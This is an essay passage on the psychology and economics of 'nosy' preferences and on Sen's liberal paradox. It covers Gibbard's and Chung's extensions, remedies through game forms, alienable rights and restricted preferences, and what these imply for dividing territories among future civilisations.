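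This doesn't show how much people would give up to enforce their values. Players who received no gift mostly targeted money that others had been given, and seem to have been correcting an unfairness that the experimenters had created in front of them. Some players who had received the gift expected others to destroy their money, so they destroyed other players' money first. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* reports a later version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision was carried out, so nobody had a reason to worry about what the others would do. Almost half still destroyed money, so retaliation can't explain all of the destruction. But the players were still competing with people in the same session over sums they could compare on a screen. They were more like a status-seeker who wants to be richer than his neighbour than like someone who objects to how the neighbour lives.

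Experiments on third-party punishment are a little more relevant, because the person who pays to punish has no stake in the outcome. In *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had an observer watch one player divide a sum of money with another. The observer could spend some of her own money to reduce the divider's earnings by three times as much. Almost two-thirds of observers punished selfish divisions, and they punished more unequal divisions more heavily. Here again, there was a victim close at hand, who had received less than half.

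### Trades that other people want to ban

The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others want to prevent them, even though it doesn't materially affect the objectors. Commercial surrogacy and kidney sales are examples. They resemble the conflicts that a division of the future has to settle more closely than burning money does, because both parties consent and the objection comes from outsiders.

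Researchers can also use kidney sales to measure what people will give up to enforce the objection, since paying donors might save patients who would otherwise die waiting. Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, surveyed 2,666 Americans about legalising payment and varied how many extra transplants it would bring. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of the gain. About 18% would switch to supporting it if the increase in transplants was large enough. Objections were strongest when the patient would pay the donor directly, which respondents considered unfair.

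The people who opposed the trade regardless of how many transplants it would add seem to put an enormous value on preventing it. But patients, not the respondents, would go without kidneys. To check that the answers were sincere, the researchers also let participants give up money to a foundation that supports compensating donors. This measures what supporters would pay to permit the trade, but not what opponents would pay to prevent it. Someone who would let strangers go without kidneys on principle might not give up a week's wages to stop the trade.

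### Convictions that people will not trade

People are less willing to bargain over some attitudes than others. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues distinguish moral convictions from equally strong attitudes that people regard as matters of taste or practical judgment. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people with stronger moral convictions wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed with them. Groups divided over a moralised issue cooperated less and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it. Timothy Ryan, in *No Compromise* (2017), found that Americans who moralised a political issue were more opposed to compromise on it and more willing to give up material gains for its sake.

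These results give reasons both for and against expecting a division to work. People who want to live far from their moral opponents could do so under a division. But someone has to negotiate the borders, and the same people are bad at agreeing on how to settle a dispute. They may also see the division itself as an unacceptable compromise.

People can feel strongly about a moral issue without believing that their view binds everyone else. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people whether, when two people disagree about a moral claim, at least one of them must be mistaken. Their subjects treated claims about robbery or cheating almost like matters of fact, but treated claims about abortion and assisted dying much more like matters of opinion, even when they had firm views. The philosopher Stephen Stich complained that such studies hadn't shown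 whether people think moral rules apply everywhere. *Folk Moral Objectivism* reports experiments that addressed this. People usually judged unjust harms to be both objectively and universally wrong, but did so much less often when the harm involved no injustice.

This supports Piazza and Sousa's account and suggests that distance and mutual tolerance will do more to settle disputes about customs than disputes about cruelty. If so, the nosy preferences most likely to survive a division of the future are those about victims who never agreed to what happens to them.

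### Why disapproval is a poor guide to price

Stated disapproval can exaggerate what people would give up to enforce it, because expressing it takes almost no effort and may even be rewarding, since it shows listeners that the speaker has good values. Fessler and colleagues expect moral judgment to become more parochial when it requires sacrifice, for instance if people had to spend their own resources to penalise wrongdoers abroad, but their interviews didn't test this. Voting for a ban is not a much better measure of what people would give up, because a single vote almost never decides the result and other taxpayers cover nearly all the cost of enforcement.

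What people spend to stop a practice can understate what they would give up to end it. If a million people would each pay a dollar to end some distant practice, each may pay nothing and hope that the others will. An observer would see no spending, even though together they would give up a million dollars if they could all commit to paying. People may also spend nothing to oppose a practice because they think they can't change it, and start spending once a treaty or a new technology gives them some influence. And some people refuse to put a price on a moral principle because they find the question insulting, so an economist who records their answer as zero is mistaken.

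### From the laboratory to the galaxies

To predict how people would react to a division of the cosmos, we would need to know how their concern changes over much greater distances and whether it adds up from place to place. The experiments compare "here" with "far away, in another society", both on Earth, and no one in these studies had to compare one distant wrong with a billion. If concern falls by a fifth and then levels off, a billion distant galaxies would still matter a great deal in total to anyone whose concern adds up, but they might hardly matter if it keeps falling. Whether people ought to care about places that nobody can reach is a separate question.

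Wealth makes extrapolation even harder. Suppose a woman's score is

log(c) + wm,

where c is what she spends on her own life, m is what she spends on preventing a distant practice, and w is one-millionth per dollar. An extra dollar for herself adds about 1/c to her score, which is more than w until c reaches a million dollars. If she has $50,000, she will spend nothing on the distant practice, and an experimenter would conclude that she doesn't care about it. If she has a billion dollars, she will spend $999 million on it. Her values are the same in both cases. With a different formula, in which her interest in the distant practice also runs out, she might stop after the first million. Experiments with pocket money can't tell us which formula is closer to the truth, and the parties to a division of galaxies would be far richer than any billionaire.

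Reflection could strengthen or weaken people's objections to what distant strangers do. Fessler and colleagues remark that people in many of the societies they studied seem to endorse universal moral rules in everyday conversation, even though their ratings soften with distance. A person who noticed this in herself might decide the softening was a mistake and become more universalist. But the deciders in Cologne overestimated how much other people's choices would resemble their own, so better information might lead some of them to leave strangers alone.

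Experimenters cannot give people galaxies or wait a thousand years while they reflect. Researchers could ask people to imagine having that much wealth and having already reflected for that long, but again, no answer would require them to give anything up.

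## How does the liberal paradox set private freedom against unanimous preference?

Most people would like a society to leave certain choices to the person concerned, and also to do what everybody wants whenever everybody wants the same thing. In 1970 Sen proved that these two aims can conflict because people have preferences about one another's private affairs. The conflict is surprising, since nobody seems to need protection from anyone else when everyone agrees.

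Sen was looking for a rule that turns every person's ranking of social states into one ranking for society. He required less of the collective ranking than the economist Kenneth Arrow had in his earlier impossibility theorem. Arrow required it to be transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Sen required only that whenever society chooses from a finite set of states, at least one of them is at least as good as every other. This rules out cycles, such as ranking x above y, y above z, and z above x. He then imposed three conditions on the rule.

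- *Unrestricted preferences.* The rule works for every logically possible combination of individual rankings. (The technical name is "unrestricted domain", but "domain" here has nothing to do with territory.)
- *The weak Pareto principle.* If every person prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of states. If a person is decisive over x and y, society ranks x above y when she prefers x, and y above x when she prefers y, whatever anyone else thinks.

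The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three.

Minimal liberalism demands much less freedom than any liberal would accept. A government could satisfy it by letting one citizen choose the colour of her walls and another choose whether to sleep on his back, while dictating everything else. This weakness makes the theorem stronger, because any society that protects more freedom runs into the same difficulty. The condition requires two decisive people because a single one could be a dictator.

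### Prude and Lewd

Sen's best-known example appears in his 1970 paper and in his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, published the same year. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that an English jury had cleared of obscenity ten years earlier. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or no one does.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No one reads it | Prude reads it |
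| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but if someone must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted further. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

Now compare the three states two at a time.

1. If we compare "no one reads it" with "Prude reads it", the only difference is what Prude reads, so he is decisive. He would rather not read it. By minimal liberalism, society ranks no one reading above Prude reading.
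2. If we compare "Lewd reads it" with "no one reads it", the only difference is what Lewd reads. He would rather read it. By minimal liberalism again, society ranks Lewd reading above no one reading.
3. Neither man is decisive between "Prude reads it" and "Lewd reads it", but both prefer the first. By the weak Pareto principle, society ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading.

Together, these imply that society ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading, Lewd reading above no one reading, and no one reading above Prude reading. Whichever state society picks, another is better according to one of the conditions. The remaining condition, unrestricted preferences, rules out the reply that the rule was never meant for people like Prude and Lewd.

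If each man exercises his right, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it. Both would have preferred Prude to read it instead of Lewd.

This doesn't quite prove the theorem, which has to hold whichever pairs of states the two people control. In the example, the two pairs have one state in common. If instead both people are decisive over the same pair, they only have to disagree about it to produce a contradiction. That leaves the case where the pairs have nothing in common. Suppose the first person is decisive over x and y, the second is decisive over z and w, and they rank the four states like this, with the best on the left:

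first person: w, x, y, z

second person: y, z, w, x.

The first person's right puts x above y, and the second person's right puts z above w. Both people prefer w to x and y to z. So society ranks w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w, which is a cycle. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, credits this case to Julian Blau and calls it the case of the two meddlers. The first person ranks x just above y, but he ranks w first and z last, although that pair is supposed to be the second person's business. The second person likewise ranks z just above w, but y first and x last.

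Weakening the assumptions a little doesn't remove the paradox. The proof needs each right to work in only one direction, so it's enough that Prude may refuse the book and Lewd may read it. Society could also choose without a consistent ranking. For instance, it might choose "Prude reads it" when all three states are available, but "no one reads it" when the only alternative is "Prude reads it". But a right gives little protection if adding a third option can cancel it. Sen therefore restates the conditions so that they exclude a state whenever the state that ought to beat it is available. All three states are then excluded, leaving society nothing to choose.

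Rival value systems often describe the same event in different terms. For example, one side may see a sacrament where the other sees blasphemy. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended the theorem to such cases in 2019 and found that individual rights could still clash with the Pareto principle, so the conflict doesn't depend on assuming that everybody describes the world in the same way.

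### When rights collide with each other

Sen's theorem assumes that each of two people is decisive over a single pair of states. Control over a territory is a much broader right, because its holder is decisive over *every* pair of states that differ only in what happens inside the territory. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that rights this broad can contradict one another even without the Pareto principle.

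Suppose Clara and Hugo are each painting a bedroom white or yellow. Clara wants her walls to match Hugo's, and Hugo wants his to differ from hers. Each is decisive about their own walls. A state is written as a pair of colours, with Clara's first.

- Hugo prefers (white, yellow) to (white, white), and only his walls differ, so society ranks (white, yellow) higher.
- Clara prefers (yellow, yellow) to (white, yellow), and only her walls differ, so society ranks (yellow, yellow) higher.
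- Hugo prefers (yellow, white) to (yellow, yellow), so society ranks (yellow, white) higher.
- Clara prefers (white, white) to (yellow, white), so society ranks (white, white) higher, and we are back where we started.

Every link in this cycle comes from one person's right over his or her own bedroom. Whatever colours the bedrooms end up, one of the two people could object that society has ranked a state wrongly on a matter that was his or hers to decide.

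Clara's preference is *conditional*, because she likes white walls only if Hugo has them too. Gibbard therefore considered a narrower right, which protects a person's choice of colour for her own walls only if she prefers that colour whatever everyone else does. Neither Clara nor Hugo has an unconditional preference of this kind, so neither has a protected claim and the cycle disappears.

These narrower rights can never form a cycle by themselves. If they did, we could follow the colour of one person's walls around the cycle, moving from each state to the one that society ranks higher. The colour changes only at the links where she is decisive, and always to one she unconditionally prefers to the one before. Her walls must return to their original colour by the end of the cycle, so she would have to prefer that colour to itself. Suzumura gives a formal version of this argument. *The effect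 of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* likewise finds that rights alone produce no cycles when preferences are unconditional in its sense.

An unconditional preference about one's own walls is a small-scale example of separability. So if everyone's values are separable, a division of territory at least avoids Gibbard's problem. The problem can arise when values are interdependent, for example when a culture that wants to be unlike its neighbours lives next to one that wants to imitate it.

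Sen's conflict isn't so easy to get rid of. Prude and Lewd can't show this, because with only one copy of the book Prude never has to decide whether to read it while Lewd is reading it too, and we can't tell whether his distaste is unconditional. But Gibbard had a second example about walls, which does show it. Suppose now that Clara prefers white for her own walls whatever Hugo does, and wants his to be white as well. Hugo prefers yellow for his own walls whatever Clara does, and wants hers to be yellow as well. Each cares more about the other's bedroom than about his or her own. With the best state on the left, their rankings are:

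Clara: (white, white), (yellow, white), (white, yellow), (yellow, yellow)

Hugo: (yellow, yellow), (yellow, white), (white, yellow), (white, white).

If Clara and Hugo each choose the colour of their own bedroom, Clara paints her walls white and Hugo paints his yellow. Both rank this state third. They rank yellow walls for Clara and white for Hugo second, although each would then have the colour they dislike in their own bedroom. Neither has conditional preferences, and the clash with the Pareto principle is as bad as before. Gibbard proved that even his narrower rights are incompatible with the Pareto principle if people can have any preferences.

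### Two civilisations

We can replace the bedrooms with territories. Suppose that each of two civilisations has a custom that the other finds abhorrent, such as eating animals in one and arranging children's marriages in the other. Nothing crosses the border between them. Each civilisation gains 1 if it keeps its own custom and loses 3 if the other keeps its custom. Let k₁ be 1 if the first civilisation keeps its custom and 0 if it abstains, and define k₂ in the same way for the second. Their scores are

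U₁ = k₁ − 3k₂

U₂ = k₂ − 3k₁.

| First civilisation | Second civilisation | First's score | Second's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its custom | keeps its custom | −2 | −2 |
| keeps its custom | abstains | 1 | −3 |
| abstains | keeps its custom | −3 | 1 |
| abstains | abstains | 0 | 0 |

Each civilisation gains a point by keeping its custom, whatever the other does. If each is free in its own territory, both keep their customs and both score −2. If both had abstained, both would have scored 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and because each civilisation is worse off by its own values, we can call the outcome worse without comparing one civilisation's points with the other's.

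The cycle has three links. Both civilisations prefer both abstaining to both keeping their customs, so the Pareto principle ranks "both abstain" above "both keep". The second civilisation's right over its own territory ranks "both keep" above "only the first keeps". The first civilisation's right ranks "only the first keeps" above "both abstain".

These values are additive, so each civilisation can decide what to do at home without considering what its neighbour does, and Gibbard's cycle can't arise. Rights alone give a clear ranking, with "both keep" at the top and "both abstain" at the bottom, but everybody prefers "both abstain" to "both keep". Additivity doesn't prevent this conflict. When the first civilisation decides about its own custom, its choice is worth 1 to itself and −3 to its neighbour, and only the 1 affects its decision.

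*The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* describes a stronger condition that does remove the conflict. Roughly, each person must put her own private features first, so that an improvement in them outweighs any difference elsewhere. Unanimous preference can then never require anyone to accept worse private features. With two civilisations, the condition holds if each loses less than 1 from the other's custom. For example, if the loss is 0.5, each scores 0.5 when both keep their customs and 0 when both give them up, so neither would agree to give them up.

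With more civilisations, much weaker objections are enough. Suppose there are 1,001 of them. Each gains 1 from its own custom but loses only 0.003 from each of the other 1,000. Any two of them would be happy to live and let live. But if all of them keep their customs, each loses 3 in total and scores −2, just as before, and they would all prefer that everyone abstain. So even if distance reduces people's objections to almost nothing, a division may still leave everyone worse off than mutual restraint would, provided that the objections add up from place to place. (If a thousand foreign customs bother people no more than ten do, the problem goes away.)

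The preferences that cause this conflict needn't involve disapproval, either. The million galaxy owners who all build simulations of themselves face the same problem.

Jealousy can also do it. In an example of Gibbard's that Mapping Ignorance retells, Alice would most like to marry Bob, and would rather marry Charlie than stay single. Bob would most like everyone to stay single, but he would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. Charlie doesn't mind what happens. Bob has the right not to marry Alice, and uses it. Alice then has the right to marry Charlie, who is willing, and does. Yet she and Bob would both have preferred to marry each other. (Because Charlie is indifferent, this example needs a slightly stronger Pareto principle, on which a change is an improvement if some people prefer it and nobody objects.)

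All these examples need nosiness on more than one side. Suppose the second civilisation doesn't care about the first one's custom, but the first still loses 3 from the second's. When both keep their customs, the first scores −2 and the second scores 1. The first would like the second to stop, but the second would gain nothing by stopping, so there is no state that both prefer. Freedom and the Pareto principle don't conflict here, and the theorem has no bearing on the case. But the first civilisation is still as unhappy as it was before. A division can therefore pass Sen's test and still leave somebody badly off, because the Pareto principle only rules out losses that everyone would agree to avoid.

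Economists often describe such losses, which one person's choice imposes on others, as externalities. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, propose among other remedies that a person should be decisive only where her choice imposes no "strong negative externalities". The term covers dislike as well as physical effects such as smoke drifting over a border. Here each civilisation's whole loss is its dislike of what the other does at home.

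### What the theorem leaves open

Sen's theorem shows that any rule that guarantees minimal liberalism and obeys the Pareto principle must break down for some combinations of preferences. It doesn't settle which condition to give up, and there are several proposals for escaping the conflict.

Suzumura reports that Sen concluded from the liberal paradox that it's unsound to apply the Pareto principle mechanically, without asking why people have the preferences they do. The paradox doesn't show that freedom is bad. Whether preferences about other people's lives should count at all is a separate question. In a passage quoted by the economist Pedro Schwartz in an Econlib essay, Sen says that no mechanism of collective choice can ultimately guarantee individual freedom. He thought it depended on people developing values that respect one another's privacy and personal choices.

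The example of the two civilisations doesn't justify coercion either. Both prefer mutual abstention to mutual indulgence, but a conqueror who suppressed only the first civilisation's custom would leave that civilisation with −3, its worst possible score. The scores in the table also leave out any value a civilisation places on running its own affairs. A civilisation that would rather live next to a hated custom than accept limits on its own doesn't prefer a treaty of mutual restraint to the division, so there is no unanimous preference to conflict with anyone's freedom.

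The theorem shows only that at least one combination of preferences produces the conflict, not that the conflict is common. A small change in preferences can remove it. If Prude hated reading the book more than he hated Lewd's reading it, he would rank Lewd reading above Prude reading. The two men would then disagree about that pair, so the Pareto principle would not rank it, and society could let Lewd have the book without contradiction.

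In 1975, Blau counted how often private freedom conflicts with unanimous preference. Two people who rank four states, with ties allowed, can produce 75 × 75 = 5,625 combinations of rankings. Only four of these, fewer than one in a thousand, lead to a conflict. He guessed that conflicts would be even rarer in larger groups.

Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen’s Liberal Paradox*, tested that guess by computer simulation and came to the opposite conclusion. They scattered 50 alternatives at random over a square, gave each person an ideal point in it, and assumed that people prefer alternatives closer to their ideal point. They then made each person decisive over one or more pairs of alternatives, also chosen at random. With three people and one pair each, liberalism and the Pareto principle conflicted in 1.5% of trials. This rose to 70% with 60 people and one pair each, and to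 95% with three people and 20 pairs each.

We can learn little about Sen's conflict in particular from these alarming numbers. In the simulations with three people, everyone agreed about roughly 432 of the 1,225 possible pairs of alternatives, but with 41 people, everyone agreed about fewer than four. The Pareto principle hardly ever applies in such a large group, so most of the contradictions must come from conflicts between rights, as Dougherty and Edward point out. Such conflicts are to be expected when a computer assigns rights at random, regardless of whether a choice is any of the person's business. A division that gives each party its own territory avoids many of these conflicts, and it avoids all of them if each party's preferences about its own territory are unconditional.

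Neither the count nor the simulations use observed preferences. To find out how often real people are in the position of the two civilisations, we would need to know how many would give up one of their own customs if others gave one up in return. The psychologists who asked people about flags and dead dogs didn't ask about such trades.

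## Can the liberal paradox be escaped?

Sen's proof is valid, so a liberal who dislikes the conclusion has to give up or reinterpret one of its conditions. Some critics think Sen misunderstood what a right is. Others think he forgot that people can bargain, and still others think he worried too much about preferences that rarely occur. Sen himself blamed the Pareto principle.

### Rights as permissions

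Sen treats a right as a power over society's ranking, but the philosopher Robert Nozick thought that rights don't determine a ranking. In a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Chang quotes, he argued that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they choose. Society can then use its ranking to choose among the remaining possibilities, "if there are any choices left to make!"

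Once Prude has declined the book and Lewd has picked it up, no alternatives remain for society to choose between. Society can still agree with both men that it would have been better for Prude to read it. This creates no contradiction, because the men's rights no longer affect how society ranks the outcomes.

Robert Sugden, Peter Gärdenfors and others turned Nozick's remark into a formal theory, as Suzumura recounts. Their usual tool is a *game form*, a game without the players' preferences, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, contrast such accounts, which concern actions and ignore preferences, with Sen's, which concerns outcomes and depends on preferences. One of their examples is the right to criticise the government. This right forbids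 the government to punish a citizen for speaking, and we can state this without knowing whether anyone prefers that she speak or keep quiet.

Game forms match ordinary ideas of freedom better in at least one respect. Suppose Clara, who wants her bedroom walls to match Hugo's, has to paint them before she sees his. She expects him to choose white, so she paints hers white, but he chooses yellow. She would now prefer yellow walls, and the colour of her walls is her own business, so by Sen's definition society has failed to respect her right. But nobody interfered with her, and she has white walls only because she guessed wrong. In *Individual Rights Revisited*, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura use another counterexample to argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (1985) argues that the theorem rests on a misleading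 account of liberty, and that Sen's 1983 defence of it doesn't work.

Supporters of game forms may well be right about what rights are. But even if two civilisations that loathe each other's customs each have a coherent permission to do as they like at home, both will still keep their customs and score −2 when they could have scored 0. Supporters of game forms don't generally deny this. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) gives conditions under which rights of this kind still conflict with the Pareto principle, for several definitions of equilibrium.

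An equilibrium is a combination of actions that people have no reason to change. If each civilisation can change only its own conduct, the only equilibrium is for both to keep their customs. If they can also agree to change together, there is no equilibrium. When both keep their customs, they would gain by agreeing to abstain, but whenever either abstains, it would gain by resuming its custom, so Sen's cycle reappears in their behaviour.

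Someone also has to choose the permissions. A founder who can foresee that both civilisations will keep their customs needs some way to judge whether that is a good result, and the game form doesn't provide one. The permissions may also be incompatible with each other. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that no system of rights can meet all four of their conditions, although *The Irrelevance of the Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism* replies that this matters only if prominent libertarians accept all four.

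### Trading rights away

If Prude and Lewd both prefer another outcome, they could make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Prude then gets his second choice instead of his last, and Lewd gets his first choice instead of his second. In 1974, Gibbard built this possibility into the definition of a right by letting people waive their rights when they would do better without them. Prude has a right to refuse the book, but if he exercises it, Lewd will read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So he waives the right. That leaves the unanimous preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading, and Lewd's right to read rather than have nobody read. Those two rankings form no cycle, and "Prude reads it" ranks first.

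Chang defends this solution and calls such rights *alienable*, meaning that their holders can give them up. He quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who held that liberalism protects a person's private sphere from unwanted interference but doesn't stop its owner from trading. On this view, Sen's supposedly liberal outcome requires someone to stop two adults from making a contract that harms nobody, which doesn't seem liberal.

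Sen objected that Gibbard's scheme sacrifices personal rights whenever they conflict with the Pareto principle. Chang answers that the scheme lets Prude's concern about Lewd override his distaste for the book only because that concern matters more to Prude himself. It would be odd to protect Prude's preferences about his own life by overruling his judgment of which preferences matter most.

Sen's second objection is that Prude may cheat. Prude agreed to read the book to keep it from Lewd, and he achieves that as soon as he has it. He would most like nobody to read it, so he will leave it unread. Lewd, who likes that outcome least, can predict this and will refuse the deal. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to watch Prude at home and check that he was really reading and not just turning the pages.

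Chang regards this as a practical difficulty that has no bearing on whether the trade would be good if it happened, and Sen conceded as much. But policing the trade changes the outcome that people are supposed to agree on. If the only deal on offer is "Prude reads it under supervision", we need to ask whether both men prefer that to Lewd's reading the book, and they may not.

Finally, Sen pointed out that the two men may not want to trade. Lewd may enjoy the thought of Prude's discomfort and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business. Chang replies that in this case Lewd doesn't prefer the trade, all things considered. There is then no unanimous preference, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Sen can preserve the conflict by defining preference as what would make a person happier, whatever he would choose. But under that definition the paradox can arise with only one person.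 Chang imagines a society of one woman who would enjoy a book but refuses to read it on moral grounds. Reading it would make her happier, but respecting her choice means letting her refuse. Few people would feel that the Pareto principle obliged them to overrule her.

By 1992 Sen saw no reason why people shouldn't exchange rights of this kind by mutual agreement. But he still doubted whether they would want to, which depends on their values and can't be settled by a theorem.

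Bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. The economist Peter Hammond, whose results appear in the University of Warwick's *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights*, argues that small groups can trade away local nuisances but are powerless against widespread ones. In the example of the 1,001 civilisations, each gains 1 from its own custom and loses 0.003 from each of the others' customs. If two of them agree to abstain, each gives up 1 and gets 0.003 in return. A pact needs at least 335 members before they benefit, and with 335 each member gains only 0.002. The 666 civilisations outside it gain slightly more than 1 each and give up nothing, so every civilisation would like the pact to exist but would prefer to stay out of it.

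### Which preferences cause no conflict?

If the troublesome combinations of preferences never occurred, Sen's theorem would still be true but nobody would need to worry about it.

Blau looked for the source of the paradox in what he called *meddlesome* preferences. A person's preferences are meddlesome if he cares more about the pair of states the other person controls than about the pair he controls himself. When two people control separate pairs, a cycle can form only if both are meddlesome.

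This result doesn't extend to large groups. None of the 1,001 civilisations is a meddler in Blau's sense, because each cares more than three hundred times as much about its own custom as about any one neighbour's, yet they all still end up with −2. We need stronger restrictions to rule out the conflict for any number of parties.

| What everyone's preferences are like | Can rights conflict with each other? | Can rights conflict with unanimous preference? |
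|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Yes | Yes |
| Each ranks the options at home in the same order, whatever others do | No | Yes |
| Each also puts home first, so that nothing elsewhere outweighs an improvement there | No | No |
| Each cares only about what happens at home | No | No |

The last row is easy to prove. Suppose there were a cycle and we followed it around, moving each time to the state that society ranks higher. When society follows one person's right, that person gains and nobody else minds. When it follows a unanimous preference, everybody gains. So somebody gains at each step and nobody ever loses, which is impossible in a cycle, because a full cycle would bring the person who gained back to where she started. The proof of the third row, which covers the sort of preferences that the economist Friedrich Breyer studied, is much the same. Nobody's situation at home ever gets worse,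 and it gets better for anyone whose right society follows.

Hammond's results make the last row look almost unavoidable. He finds that, except in rare special cases, society can respect everyone's rights only if the rights cover independent parts of the world and each person is indifferent to how others use theirs. This holds with or without the Pareto principle, and also for the equilibria of game forms. The two civilisations seem to be one of the exceptions, since their rights alone never conflict even though each is far from indifferent to how the other uses its rights.

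Sen noticed a much cheaper way to remove the clash with the Pareto principle. It is enough if one person respects everyone else's rights, always prefers the state those rights favour, and wants that preference to count. Such a person agrees with every right and takes part in every unanimous preference, so any cycle in society's ranking would have to be a cycle in her own. (She can't help Clara and Hugo in Gibbard's first example, where the rights themselves go round in a circle and nobody could consistently agree with all of them.)

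That one liberal makes very little practical difference. Suppose a third, tolerant civilisation with no unusual customs joins the first two, and would rather see both do as they please at home. Support for the trade is no longer unanimous, so the paradox disappears. But the first two still score −2 each and would still like to sign a treaty. Chang observes that the liberal's disapproval only means that the Pareto principle doesn't *require* the trade. It gives her no power to stop it. Her presence is a solution if the sole worry was logical consistency, but it doesn't help the people concerned if the worry was that freedom leaves them in a situation they would all give something up to escape.

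Another possible escape is to persuade everyone not to care what others do. Mapping Ignorance dismisses this hope as a simple-minded utopia, since many social problems exist because some people want to do what others consider wrong. The interviews about flags and dead dogs also suggest that the hope is unrealistic.

Some philosophers would say that nobody is free merely because other people happen to be tolerant. On Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere if his mood changed. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that freedom in Pettit's sense is formally very similar to Sen's and runs into a version of the same paradox, and that a republican can't easily escape it by restricting preferences. This seems right. If my liberty is secure only while my neighbours have agreeable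 preferences, it depends on their goodwill, which is what republicans object to.

### Setting unanimity aside

Sen instead concluded from his theorem that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. He did see something central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members want. But Prude and Lewd agree for unrelated reasons, and neither reason concerns whether the reader would enjoy the book.

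Sen therefore distinguished between the preferences a person has and those he wants society to count. Suppose Lewd respects Prude's right to choose his own books. He would still be delighted if Prude had to read the novel, but he asks society to ignore that delight and count only his wish to read it himself. The unanimous preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading then no longer counts. The two remaining rankings, one from each man's right, together put Lewd reading first, nobody reading second and Prude reading last.

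If Lewd makes this request himself, nobody has a complaint. The case is harder when neither man holds anything back and an outsider decides that their wishes about each other shouldn't count. Chang argues that this fails to respect the people the rights are supposed to protect, because the outsider tells them not to pursue what they want even though nobody objects. He cites J. J. C. Smart's charge of "rule worship", which Smart aimed at moralists who would keep a rule even when breaking it would prevent suffering. A judge who voided Prude and Lewd's contract in the name of liberalism would be open to that charge.

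Sen's position looks stronger if the two civilisations have made no agreement. Suppose a powerful third party learns that both would prefer mutual abstention, and bans both customs without consulting them. By the Pareto principle, the result is an improvement. But the civilisations can prefer an outcome without authorising anyone to bring it about, and a liberal can think that only they may give up their rights. So it makes sense to follow the Pareto principle when the holders of the rights choose to act on it, and to distrust it as a justification for others to act without their consent. Sen and Gibbard could probably both accept that much.

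### When people disagree about what is private

All these escapes assume that everyone knows which matters belong to whom. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, drops that assumption. He adds each person's *perspective* to the preferences that the social rule usually takes as input, so two people can see the same state of the world as different things. His results imply that as perspectives become more diverse, it can quickly become impossible to make any social choice consistent with everyone's basic rights.

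Suppose a son wants to leave his family's religion. To him, leaving and staying differ only in what he believes. His father believes that a family shares a single soul, so he thinks the two outcomes differ in the condition of his *own* soul. If each man decides the matters he sees as private, society has to rank the son's leaving both above and below his staying. Neither man thinks he is meddling, and the contradiction does not depend on the Pareto principle.

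A natural reply is to define rights more cautiously. A person would decide between two states if he sees them as differing only in his own affairs, unconditionally prefers one way of conducting those affairs to the other, and faces no objection from anyone who sees the states differently. Objections from people who share his perspective don't count, because they agree that the matter is his. This definition removes the contradiction between father and son by taking away both claims, so the son loses his freedom of religion because his father holds a particular theory of souls.

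The cautious rights can still conflict once there are four people and four states. In the following example, Ana and Cleo share one perspective, and Ben and Dov share another.

| | Sees as a private choice | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | w or x | z, w, x, y |
| Ben | x or y | w, x, y, z |
| Cleo | y or z | x, y, z, w |
| Dov | z or w | y, z, w, x |

Ana prefers w to x. Ben and Dov, who see those states differently, prefer w too. Cleo prefers x, but she shares Ana's perspective and so accepts that the choice is Ana's. Society therefore ranks w above x. By the same reasoning, society follows Ben in ranking x above y, Cleo in ranking y above z, and Dov in ranking z above w, and these rankings form a cycle.

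If all four shared a single perspective, unconditional preferences would prevent any cycle, by Gibbard's argument. A cycle is also impossible if no two people share a perspective on any of the choices. Each cautious right then applies only when nobody objects, so every step around the cycle would benefit somebody and harm no one. But such a diverse society avoids contradiction only because its members' rights lapse as soon as anyone objects, which leaves them with hardly any protection.

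### What this means for separate territories

For civilisations that hold separate territories, the permissions view is the easiest to put into practice. A constitution can specify who controls each territory and what nobody may do to another's, whatever the parties prefer. The view also suits parties who will never trust one another, since it only requires them to stay on their own side of the border. Parties with nosy preferences will have to put up with whatever the constitution allows in other territories.

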